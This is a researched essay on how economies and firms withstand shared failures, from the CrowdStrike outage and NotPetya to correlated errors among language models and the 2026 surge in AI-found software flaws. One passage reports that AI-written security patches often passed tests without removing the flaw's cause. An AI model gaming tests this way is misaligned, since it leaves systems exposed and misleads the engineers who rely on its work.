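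Firms can replace one input with another more easily when they have more time. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when switching is easier. Carvalho and colleagues put it at about 1.2 over one year. They cite one study that found values of 0.2 to 0.6 over a few months and another that found 4.7 to 8 over seven years. The studies cover different countries and kinds of goods, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern is right, an AI failure that stopped factories for a week would end before firms had made most of these adjustments.

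Whole economies also have more options than single companies, as Calvó López and Golub argue in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains*. A factory that depends on natural gas may have to close when gas is scarce, but its customers can import the product from a country where gas is cheaper. Their example is Germany, which faced the loss of Russian gas in 2022. It found other suppliers, used less gas, and avoided the industrial collapse that some had feared.

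Trade adapted to the American tariffs of 2025 in a similar way. US imports from China fell by 29% that year, according to a World Trade Organization outlook on eTrade for all, while China sent more of its exports to Asia, Africa and Latin America. World trade still grew by 3.4%, which the World Bank called "remarkably resilient". The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) was more cautious about the economy's good performance that year. The tariffs were lower than the United States had first announced, and companies had bought goods early to avoid them, which gave only temporary relief.

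A harder test came in 2026, when war closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil had passed. The IMF estimated that the closure would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points that year if nobody had adjusted supply. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the actual loss was about 0.3 points. The loss was smaller because Gulf producers rerouted oil, producers elsewhere pumped more, and buyers drew on their stocks. The world economy also needed less oil per unit of output than it once had.

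The remaining damage was very uneven. The IMF expected the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 10%, and the average oil price to be about 41% higher than in 2025. It also warned that stocks were falling to levels at which prices could jump. Such stocks can protect an economy for some months, but they have to be refilled.

AI chips would probably be harder to replace than oil. A refinery can often switch to oil from another country, but engineers may need a year or more to redesign an advanced chip for another company's factory. New chip factories take years to build, and few existing ones could take over the work. Stockpiles also offer less protection. Oil keeps its value in storage for years, but AI chips lose value each time a better chip comes out, so companies have little reason to stockpile them.

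## The CrowdStrike outage and dependence on shared software and AI models

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. A software company can disrupt its customers' work within minutes because one update can reach all of them at once, whereas a parts factory's customers can often keep working for a few days after it stops, using the parts they have. AI did not cause the outage, but many companies now depend on a few AI models in much the same way.

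### A missing 21st value

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. The company often sends it new rules for detecting the latest methods of attack. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule that could check 21 values, but the program that applied the rules received only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). This did no harm at first because the early rules accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never looked for it. One of the rules released on 19 July did check the 21st value. The program tried to read it from memory beyond the end of its list and crashed.

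CrowdStrike's tests missed the problem because the test rules also accepted anything in the 21st place. A separate checking program approved the new rule because it was written on the assumption that all 21 values would be there. The company then sent the update to all its customers at once without trying it on a small group first.

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole computer. It also loads early during startup to catch malicious programs before they run, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected the machines that had not yet received it. Someone generally had to repair the others by hand, one at a time.

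Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. If each repair took 15 minutes, the work would have occupied about 53,000 people for a 40-hour week. Everyone needed technicians at once and there were too few, as with masks in early 2020. By 29 July, about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online.

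### Hospitals, airlines and insurers

The outage did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers include many organizations that run essential services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals by testing every few hours whether their online services responded. The study found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly involved in patient care, such as those providing access to scans and health records. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% of the outages that were timed lasted more than two days.

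Some of these services may have failed for other reasons, but the timing strongly suggests that the update was responsible. Tully and colleagues recorded 128 failures of one kind of health-record connection that day, up from an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. They did not measure harm to patients, and some hospitals may have had ways to keep working that the scans could not detect.

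The insurer Parametrix estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that the outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Health care lost $1.9 billion and banking $1.1 billion. Six airlines lost about $860 million, or 0.46% of their annual revenue, while 130 manufacturers together lost only $36 million, or 0.001%. How much a company lost therefore depended far more on its use of the product than on its size. The figures are early estimates, and Parametrix sells insurance against such outages.

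These companies were some of the richest in the world, but insurance covered little of their losses. Parametrix expected it to pay for 10% to 20%, because many policies had low limits and high deductibles. Gorelick (2024) reported for Bloomberg that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the analytics firm CyberCube also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. According to CIO Dive, CyberCube estimated insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, which could have made the outage the worst single loss for cyber insurers in 20 years.

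### Why China barely noticed

North America had the worst travel disruption. Airlines there cancelled 98% more flights in July 2024 than in June, compared with a 35% rise in Europe, according to Airport Technology. The monthly totals also reflect weather and other problems, but the pattern is consistent with CrowdStrike earning roughly two-thirds of its revenue in the United States. Oxford Economics' *CrowdStrike update grounds thousands of flights* (2024) counted more than 10,000 cancellations worldwide in three days, affecting about 1.4 million passengers.

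China was largely unaffected, although about 87% of the personal computers shipped there the previous year ran Windows, according to OODA Loop. Few Chinese organizations used CrowdStrike, and KrASIA reported that the outages in China were mostly at foreign firms. Indonesia also avoided the worst effects because CrowdStrike had few customers there, a local security expert said in ABC's *China got through the CrowdStrike meltdown virtually unscathed. Here’s why* (2024). Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

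Wealth probably explains part of this pattern. Falcon is made for organizations that have a lot to protect and can spend money on security, and rich countries have more of them. But China has many such organizations too. It escaped mainly because they preferred domestic suppliers, so a fault at a Chinese supplier could cause a similar outage there. Testing the role of wealth would require comparing national income, CrowdStrike's market share and losses from the outage across many countries, but Microsoft's published count gives only a world total.

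Companies that used the same product also recovered at different speeds. The outage hit every airline in the Fortune 500, but Delta and its affiliates accounted for two-thirds of the world's cancelled flights from 19 to 21 July, according to Airport Technology. How quickly each airline recovered depended on its other systems and its ability to reorganize crews and planes, as well as on money.

### The server in Ghana

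In an earlier disaster, a backup survived by luck. In June 2017, Russian military hackers used an update to Ukrainian accounting software to release NotPetya, a program that spread between computers and made their data unreadable. It reached the Danish shipping company Maersk and disabled its computers around the world. The journalist Andy Greenberg reconstructed the attack and recovery for *Wired* in 2018.

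To rebuild its network, Maersk needed the records that determined what each user and computer could access. The company kept these on about 150 servers, which constantly copied changes to one another. This protected well against the failure of a single server, but all the servers were on the same network, and NotPetya wiped every one it could reach. Maersk's staff eventually found one intact copy in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried the hard drive to Britain by way of Nigeria. Maersk put the cost of the attack at up to $300 million.

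The server in Ghana was an accidental form of redundancy. Suppose each of 150 servers is offline 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and that these interruptions are independent. The chance that at least one is offline at a given moment is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ = 14%

If better power supplies cut the time offline to 0.01%, the chance falls to 1.5%. This makes the company safer on ordinary days but less likely to have a copy that happens to be offline when an attack reaches everything connected. Economic growth removes many such accidental fallbacks, including old machines not yet replaced and branches that still use paper. A richer company can easily afford a deliberate substitute, since a disconnected copy of Maersk's records would have cost very little compared with the $300 million loss. But someone has to realize in advance that the existing copies can all fail together.

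### Cloud outages in 2025

Many companies now rent computing power from large cloud providers instead of running their own servers. Four outages in 2025 showed how far a small error at such a provider can spread. The causes and times in the table come from the providers' own incident reports.

| Date | Provider | Cause | Time to full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Google Cloud | New code crashed when it met a policy with blank fields | More than 7 hours |
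| 19–20 October | Amazon Web Services | Two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service | About 15 hours |
| 29 October | Microsoft Azure | A faulty configuration change in the service that directs web traffic | More than 8 hours |
| 18 November | Cloudflare | A file for detecting bots grew too large for the software that read it | Nearly 6 hours |

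At Google and Cloudflare, as at CrowdStrike, the software distributed a bad file across the network before anyone noticed the problem. None of these outages involved an attack or the loss of a building. Google and Cloudflare recovered much faster than CrowdStrike's customers did, mainly because they could correct their own systems centrally without having to visit millions of customers' machines.

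AI services can fail in the same ways. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from its network, and users had trouble reaching ChatGPT for much of the day. The Cloudflare outage that November interrupted both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, because both companies used Cloudflare to handle traffic to their websites. A customer who subscribed to one as a backup for the other could have lost both, which is the same problem as the shared power station in the supply-chain example.

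### How a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

Users notice an outage immediately but may not notice when a working AI model gives them all the same wrong answer. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can reduce the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

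In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the second name on the same list. If each uses its own evaluator, the second firm chooses from a separate ranking, which can correct a mistake in the first.

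For example, suppose there are two suitable candidates and one unsuitable one, and the rankings treat the two suitable candidates alike. The methods place the unsuitable candidate as follows:

| Position of the unsuitable candidate | Human evaluator | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 51% |
| Last | 40% | 44% |

A firm hiring alone would do better with the algorithm, which gives it a suitable employee 95% of the time instead of 80%. But if both firms use it, the second to hire gets the unsuitable candidate 51% of the time. On average, 72% of the hires are suitable, compared with 74% if the firms use separate human evaluators. Neither firm would benefit from switching back to its own evaluator while the other keeps the algorithm, because its chance of a suitable hire would fall to 71%.

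The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare there. But both results concern ordinary decisions and provide little evidence about a rare error that affects every user at once.

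### Measurements of shared errors

Companies could avoid sharing a single algorithm by using AI models from different suppliers, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two sets of multiple-choice answers. In the first set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choices among the three wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. In the second set, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices.

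Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often than others. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The questions may explain part of this agreement, since a tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share an error. Still, the results weaken the assumption that models from competing companies fail independently.

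Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that used randomly chosen language models to rank real résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some applicants probably deserved rejection by every firm, so the difference does not measure unfairness. But it does show that applicants whom the models underrated would have gained little from being assessed by a second or third firm.

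Several tests from 2026 showed the same problem in other kinds of work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

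*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that when three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google predicted future events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research put the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. By the variance formula used earlier for AI traders, averaging three equally good forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance of their error by only 15%. At 0.2, a typical value for people, the reduction is 53%. Some shared error is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction. The human forecasters also answered different questions from the models, so the size of the gap between people and models is uncertain.

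Choosing models for their differences reduces shared errors more than choosing different suppliers does. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. Among the most advanced models, the correlation between errors was 0.42 for different suppliers and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. The correlation was only 0.07 between an advanced model and an open-weight one, which users can download and run themselves. But the open-weight models were less accurate, and a mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a group of advanced models from three suppliers.

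In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models that differ from one another without sacrificing accuracy. They used a file-compression program to measure how much the patterns in two models' answers had in common, since text with shared patterns takes up less space when compressed together. Among 38 models, groups of five chosen to differ by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers in a majority vote than equally capable groups chosen at random. This helps users who can afford to run five models, but most of the errors remain.

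### Similar models in finance

Shared errors could be especially harmful in financial markets, where many traders selling at once can cause a crash. In a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, Stephen Cecchetti, Robin Lumsdaine, Tuomas Peltonen and Antonio Sánchez Serrano identify similarity between models as one way AI could increase such threats. If banks use similar models on similar data, they may take the same risks and try to reduce them at the same time.

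Lumsdaine chaired a debate on this question in May 2026, recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at MIT, described a simulation in which AI traders could observe the whole market and react immediately. Once they made up about 6% of the market, trading became synchronized and one crisis followed another. Kedrosky called the work experimental, and the result depends on how closely the simulated traders watch and imitate one another.

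The economist Thierry Foucault doubted that AI would necessarily make investors behave alike. One marketplace offers more than 4,000 data sets, and investors who feed different data into the same algorithm can reach different conclusions. This is consistent with the trading experiments by Ross and colleagues, in which AI traders moved prices away from true value only when they all read the same false commentary. Hariom Tatsat, who works on AI risk at Barclays, recommended using models from several vendors for important decisions. The measurements above suggest that banks would also need to check whether those models make different mistakes.

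### When people have to take over from AI

People are the most obvious fallback when an AI system fails, but they may lose skill or attention if they are used to its help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and measure their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

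*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

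The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. With a drop of that size, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 (95% confidence interval: 16 to 105). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

AI may not have caused the whole decline. The centres performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from waiting lists. Doctors may have been more tired or hurried, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the original rate, though the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. If the only change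 were that doctors had become worse at working without AI, their examinations with AI should have been at least as good as before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

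| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after people go back to working without AI.

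Even a temporary loss of skill could matter in an outage, because people would have to take over immediately. The Norwegian results average each doctor's performance over a long period, so they could hide a dip in the first days. Both studies followed doctors who had learned to work without AI, so the results don't show how well a doctor who had always used it would manage alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence so far makes a stronger case for regular practice without AI than for the claim that AI makes doctors worse.

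### Whether large providers are still safer

Outages at large providers attract attention because many customers go down together, but the small systems these providers replace also fail. Suppose 100 firms run their own servers, and each loses 40 hours a year at different times. They then move to a shared provider that fails for 10 hours a year. The total falls from 4,000 firm-hours to 1,000, but the firms now all go down at the same time. The move makes sense unless an hour of failing together does each firm more than four times as much harm as an hour of failing alone. The extra harm could be small for an online shop and very large for a hospital that has to send patients to another hospital on the same system.

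Large providers can also employ specialists whom a small firm cannot afford, and they can correct a problem for everyone at once. Parametrix found that cloud-based systems recovered faster from the CrowdStrike outage than industries relying on physical computers. Rapid updates also protect customers. If CrowdStrike waited days to distribute a new rule, attackers could exploit the delay, a danger that grows as AI finds more software flaws. The company has since introduced staged releases, in which an update goes to a small group before the rest, and lets customers decide when to install it. If the faulty update had gone first to 1% of the machines that crashed and been stopped there, it would have disabled 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

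Rich users can protect themselves further by paying for a second provider. If each provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, a customer with only one loses about 44 hours of service a year. Adding a second cuts this to about four and a half hours, even if a tenth of each provider's failures come from a shared cause. Wealth helps much less against errors in AI models, because the second model often gives the same wrong answer.

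Some companies that could buy a backup don't. In 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped direct internet users to websites, made many popular sites unreachable. *No Time for Downtime* (2022) tracked 168,000 of Dyn's customers afterwards and found that whether they changed providers or added a second one depended on their industry and how popular their sites were. A backup also has to replace the part that fails. A second cloud provider would not have helped a company that ran Falcon on all its computers, but using different security software on half of them would have kept that half working.

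Records of famous outages cannot show whether shared providers make societies more resilient, because nobody counts the small failures those providers prevented. Researchers would need to compare the hours firms lost to outages before and after they moved to a shared provider, and measure how many other firms went down at the same time and how much that added to each firm's losses. They would also need to know which suppliers the providers have in common. For AI models, the equivalent test would compare the same decisions made by people working separately, by one shared model and by several different models, and record how many errors each produced and how often those errors coincided. Tully and colleagues know of no organization that can monitor outages across American health care in close to real time, so even a country that can afford good backups may not know where it needs them.

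## Software flaws found by AI in 2026 and who can repair them

The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, but attackers can also exploit mistakes in software. Some flaws let an outsider steal data or take over a computer, and in 2026 AI models became good enough to find them in very large numbers. The same search helps both programmers who repair flaws and criminals who want to break in. This makes 2026 a real-world test of Leigh's argument that safety depends on whether defensive capacity grows as fast as dangerous capability.

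On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it kept from the public because of its ability to find software flaws. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), reports that in tests the model found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find flaws. The skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which also make AI models valuable to businesses, so in this case growth and danger have a common source.

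### Twice as many recorded flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws recorded in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI.

Microsoft released more than 1,400 security fixes in October (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Another 1,093 in November brought its total for the year above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, Microsoft had averaged about 100 a month. The company credits AI for the increase.

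These numbers are partly good news, because Microsoft's products already contained those 5,100 flaws and customers can now install the repairs. Attackers were already using only one of the flaws repaired in the October release and one in the November release.

### What a steady 1.4% implies

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and this share has stayed nearly constant. It sounds reassuring, but a constant share of a doubled total is twice as many exploited flaws:

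48,150 × 1.4% ≈ 670

100,222 × 1.4% ≈ 1,400

If the additional flaws had been useless to attackers, the number exploited would have stayed near 670 and the share would have fallen to about 0.7%. The number exploited may still rise, since attackers can start using a flaw long after its discovery.

Google's security researchers use a much narrower count, which also rose. They found 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than 2025's.

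The flaws that AI finds may be less useful to attackers than other flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI had so far helped people who study flaws more than people who exploit them. By November, attackers had used 2 of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. At the usual exploitation rate of 1.4%, the expected number is about six, and two or fewer would occur by chance roughly one time in twenty. But many of these flaws are recent, so attackers have had less time to use them.

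None of these counts measures losses, so they cannot show whether damage doubled along with the number of exploited flaws. One exploited flaw might let attackers into a single company or into thousands, and the NotPetya attack cost Maersk alone up to $300 million. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warns that extreme losses from a future attack could leave financial institutions short of funds or insolvent.

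### From discovery to an installed patch

After AI finds a software flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, which protects users only once they install it. AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than these later steps.

Anthropic tracks most of these steps for the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. The table shows the totals from its public dashboard for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

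| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| AI models find a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms review it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirm that it is real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report, in some cases without a review | 5,087 |
| Maintainers respond | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a patch | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and maintainers had released patches for 12% of those reported to them. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic points out that patches take a long time to create.

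VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It reviews Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organizations its models to search for flaws. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's count of possible flaws grew by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed in its public ledger grew by 15. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.

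Anthropic had not answered the magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared. The company had acknowledged the delay a month earlier in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), where it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models find.

The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts in *Glasswing* and found that the dashboard's 629 includes patches for flaws that the ledger does not yet mark as fixed. Neither figure includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products without announcing them. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and that Anthropic has an interest in its models looking useful. By either count, maintainers have not yet repaired most of the open-source flaws reported to them.

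Incorrect reports add to the delay. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the first 34, he found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, and he was still assessing nine. By contrast, Anthropic lists 94.2% of reviewed findings as real. One reason for the difference is that outside firms had checked only a sixth of the total, and some projects had asked for unchecked reports. Another is that the 94.2% includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

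Checking reports more carefully may lead to more repairs. Cornelißen's own group found 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, verified each one before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed 80%. The sample is small, and these flaws may have been easier to repair than most, but careful checking at least spares maintainers some work.

AI can write patches too, though engineers still have to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models from the first half of 2026 on six serious and complicated flaws. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking anything else, which few did. The models often fixed only part of the problem or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The six flaws were unusually hard, and newer models may do better.

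### Patches that users have not installed

A released patch can increase the danger for anyone slow to install it, because attackers can study the patch to learn about the flaw. Google's researchers attribute this year's rise in exploitation mainly to attackers who moved quickly on serious flaws, not to a large number of flaws unknown to the software's makers. In October, Infosecurity Magazine, citing the rating agency Moody's, reported that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

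Companies have good reason not to install every patch right away, because a patch can break other software. If each fix has a 0.01% chance of disrupting an important program, a monthly release with 100 fixes has about a 1% chance of disrupting one, and a release with 1,100 fixes has about a 10% chance. A careful company will want to test the larger release for longer, and attackers can use that time to exploit the unpatched flaws.

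If defenders worldwide could identify in advance exactly which 1.4% of flaws attackers will use, they would have about 1,400 urgent flaws to repair this year instead of 100,000. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation and by what a flaw could expose, rather than by severity scores alone. However, some of that evidence arrives only after the first victims have been attacked.

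### Who can afford good defences

The best tools went first to companies in a rich country. Anthropic initially invited a small group of American technology, cybersecurity, financial and open-source software firms to use Mythos Preview, according to Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026). By October it had widened access through a three-tier system, described in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. OpenAI also restricted access to its cybersecurity model.

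Early access can protect people who don't have it. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital in Kenya can install the same patch as a bank in New York. But a bank that uses early access to find flaws in its in-house software mainly protects its own customers.

The head start is also short. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the European Central Bank's forum in June that freely available models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced restricted ones. She also warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that users can break the safeguards on such models. A company with early access that takes a year to repair the flaws it finds could therefore lose most of the benefit.

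Richer countries are probably better able to use that time. Adrian and colleagues argue that banks in emerging and developing economies depend on the same global software as banks elsewhere, but have fewer security resources and less access to advanced defensive tools. These banks also rely more on small suppliers for custom-made programs, which can delay patches, but AI is less effective against such programs. A good test of the argument would be to compare how many days banks in different countries take to install the same patch.

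Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, also writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries. But good networks can still be insecure, and attackers have more to target in a country with more of its economy online.

Small firms in rich countries face a similar disadvantage. A security specialist who costs $150,000 a year takes up 0.015% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in sales, but 5% at a company with $3 million. The small company may still be safer if it rents all its software from a large provider that installs patches for it. But it then depends on that provider and risks failing at the same time as the provider's other customers.

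### Repairs that no single user can buy

Money is least useful before a patch exists. Large banks and small shops often run the same open-source components, many of which volunteers maintain in their spare time. A bank can hire people to install a patch within an hour of its release, but before the release it is as exposed as the shop unless it can repair the code itself or switch off the affected program.

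The volunteers now have more reports to deal with but no more time. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, because there are so many. Its maintainers no longer have to handle these reports confidentially, but attackers can read them too. Anthropic's new service scans open-source projects for free, but maintainers still have to check the findings and repair the flaws.

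Companies that use a program could pay for its maintenance, but each has a reason to let others pay instead. Adrian and colleagues argue for government involvement partly because private firms have too little reason to protect others from cyberattacks. If AI-driven growth raises tax revenue, a government could use some of it to pay maintainers. One engineer repairing a widely used component would protect companies in every country, including those that could not afford to contribute.

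### Will defenders stay ahead?

Optimists expect AI to remove the software flaws that have built up over decades and then catch new ones before release, leaving attackers with few flaws to exploit. Pessimists expect programmers to keep adding flaws, and attackers to keep finding them with better models, indefinitely.

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose defenders repair a share *r* of the remaining flaws each year, and new software adds *n* more:

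flaws next year = flaws this year × (1 − *r*) + *n*

The number of flaws eventually settles at *n*/*r*, however many there were at the start. The table also includes the chance that attackers will use any given flaw in a year. All the numbers are invented.

| | New flaws a year | Share repaired a year | Flaws remaining in the long run | Chance of attackers using each | Exploited a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
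| Before AI | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| AI speeds up repair and attack | 100 | 40% | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| Programmers also write three times as much software | 300 | 40% | 750 | 4% | 30 |
| AI instead halves the flaws in new software | 50 | 40% | 125 | 4% | 5 |

To gain a lasting advantage, defenders therefore need to do more than fix old flaws. They also need new software to contain fewer flaws, or they need to repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. AI-driven growth could make this harder, since companies would write more software and use it to run more of their business.

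The IMF's blog post supports part of the optimistic forecast by pointing out that AI can remove flaws while programmers are still developing a program. AI is also finding old flaws very quickly. But this progress may not last, because each stronger model can uncover flaws that earlier tools missed. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg that more than a million automated tests had failed to detect.

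Repeated discoveries might reveal whether old flaws are running out. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* flaws, with *c* in common, a rough estimate of the total is

total flaws ≈ *a* × *b* ÷ *c*

The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate the total number of flaws. If one search found 100 flaws, another found 80, and 40 were the same, there would be about 200 in all. Anthropic's ledger marks 1,654 of its 7,349 entries as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as flaws that its models had also found separately. This could mean that the number of flaws is limited. But similar models tend to notice the same things and make the same mistakes, so the overlap could be high even if many other flaws remain. A better test would compare searches that use very different methods.

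The evidence for a continuing race is stronger now. Maintainers cannot keep up with the reports they receive, while attackers are exploiting more flaws and moving faster once inside a network. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's estimate that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer to others in 2025, 65% less than in 2024. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders, but Google's figures also suggest that defenders have less time to react.

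Officials disagree about whether attackers or defenders are ahead now. In May, the IMF wrote that attackers have the advantage because they can find and use flaws faster than defenders can repair them. In June, Breeden spoke of the need to "maintain the advantage of cyber defenders". Both could be right about different things, since defenders had the better models but also had more work to do. They have to repair every flaw that matters, because an attacker needs only one. Even if defenders eventually win, the years before they have repaired the old flaws could be dangerous.

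### Preparing for attacks that succeed

Some attacks will get through, so wealth may help more by limiting damage than by preventing every break-in. A bank can divide its network into sections so that someone who enters through an employee's laptop cannot reach the payment system. The IMF considers such barriers costly and complex but among the most effective defences. They also limit the damage from attacks that use flaws nobody has discovered yet.

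Breeden advised authorities to expect attacks that disrupt many firms at once. She asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, and whether banks should be able to take over one another's basic services. A backup running the same software could have the same flaw, so it would need to differ in the parts attackers are likely to exploit. Her example of banks covering for each other was Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022. Ukraine is much poorer than Britain, but the war gave its banks an urgent reason to prepare for disruption.

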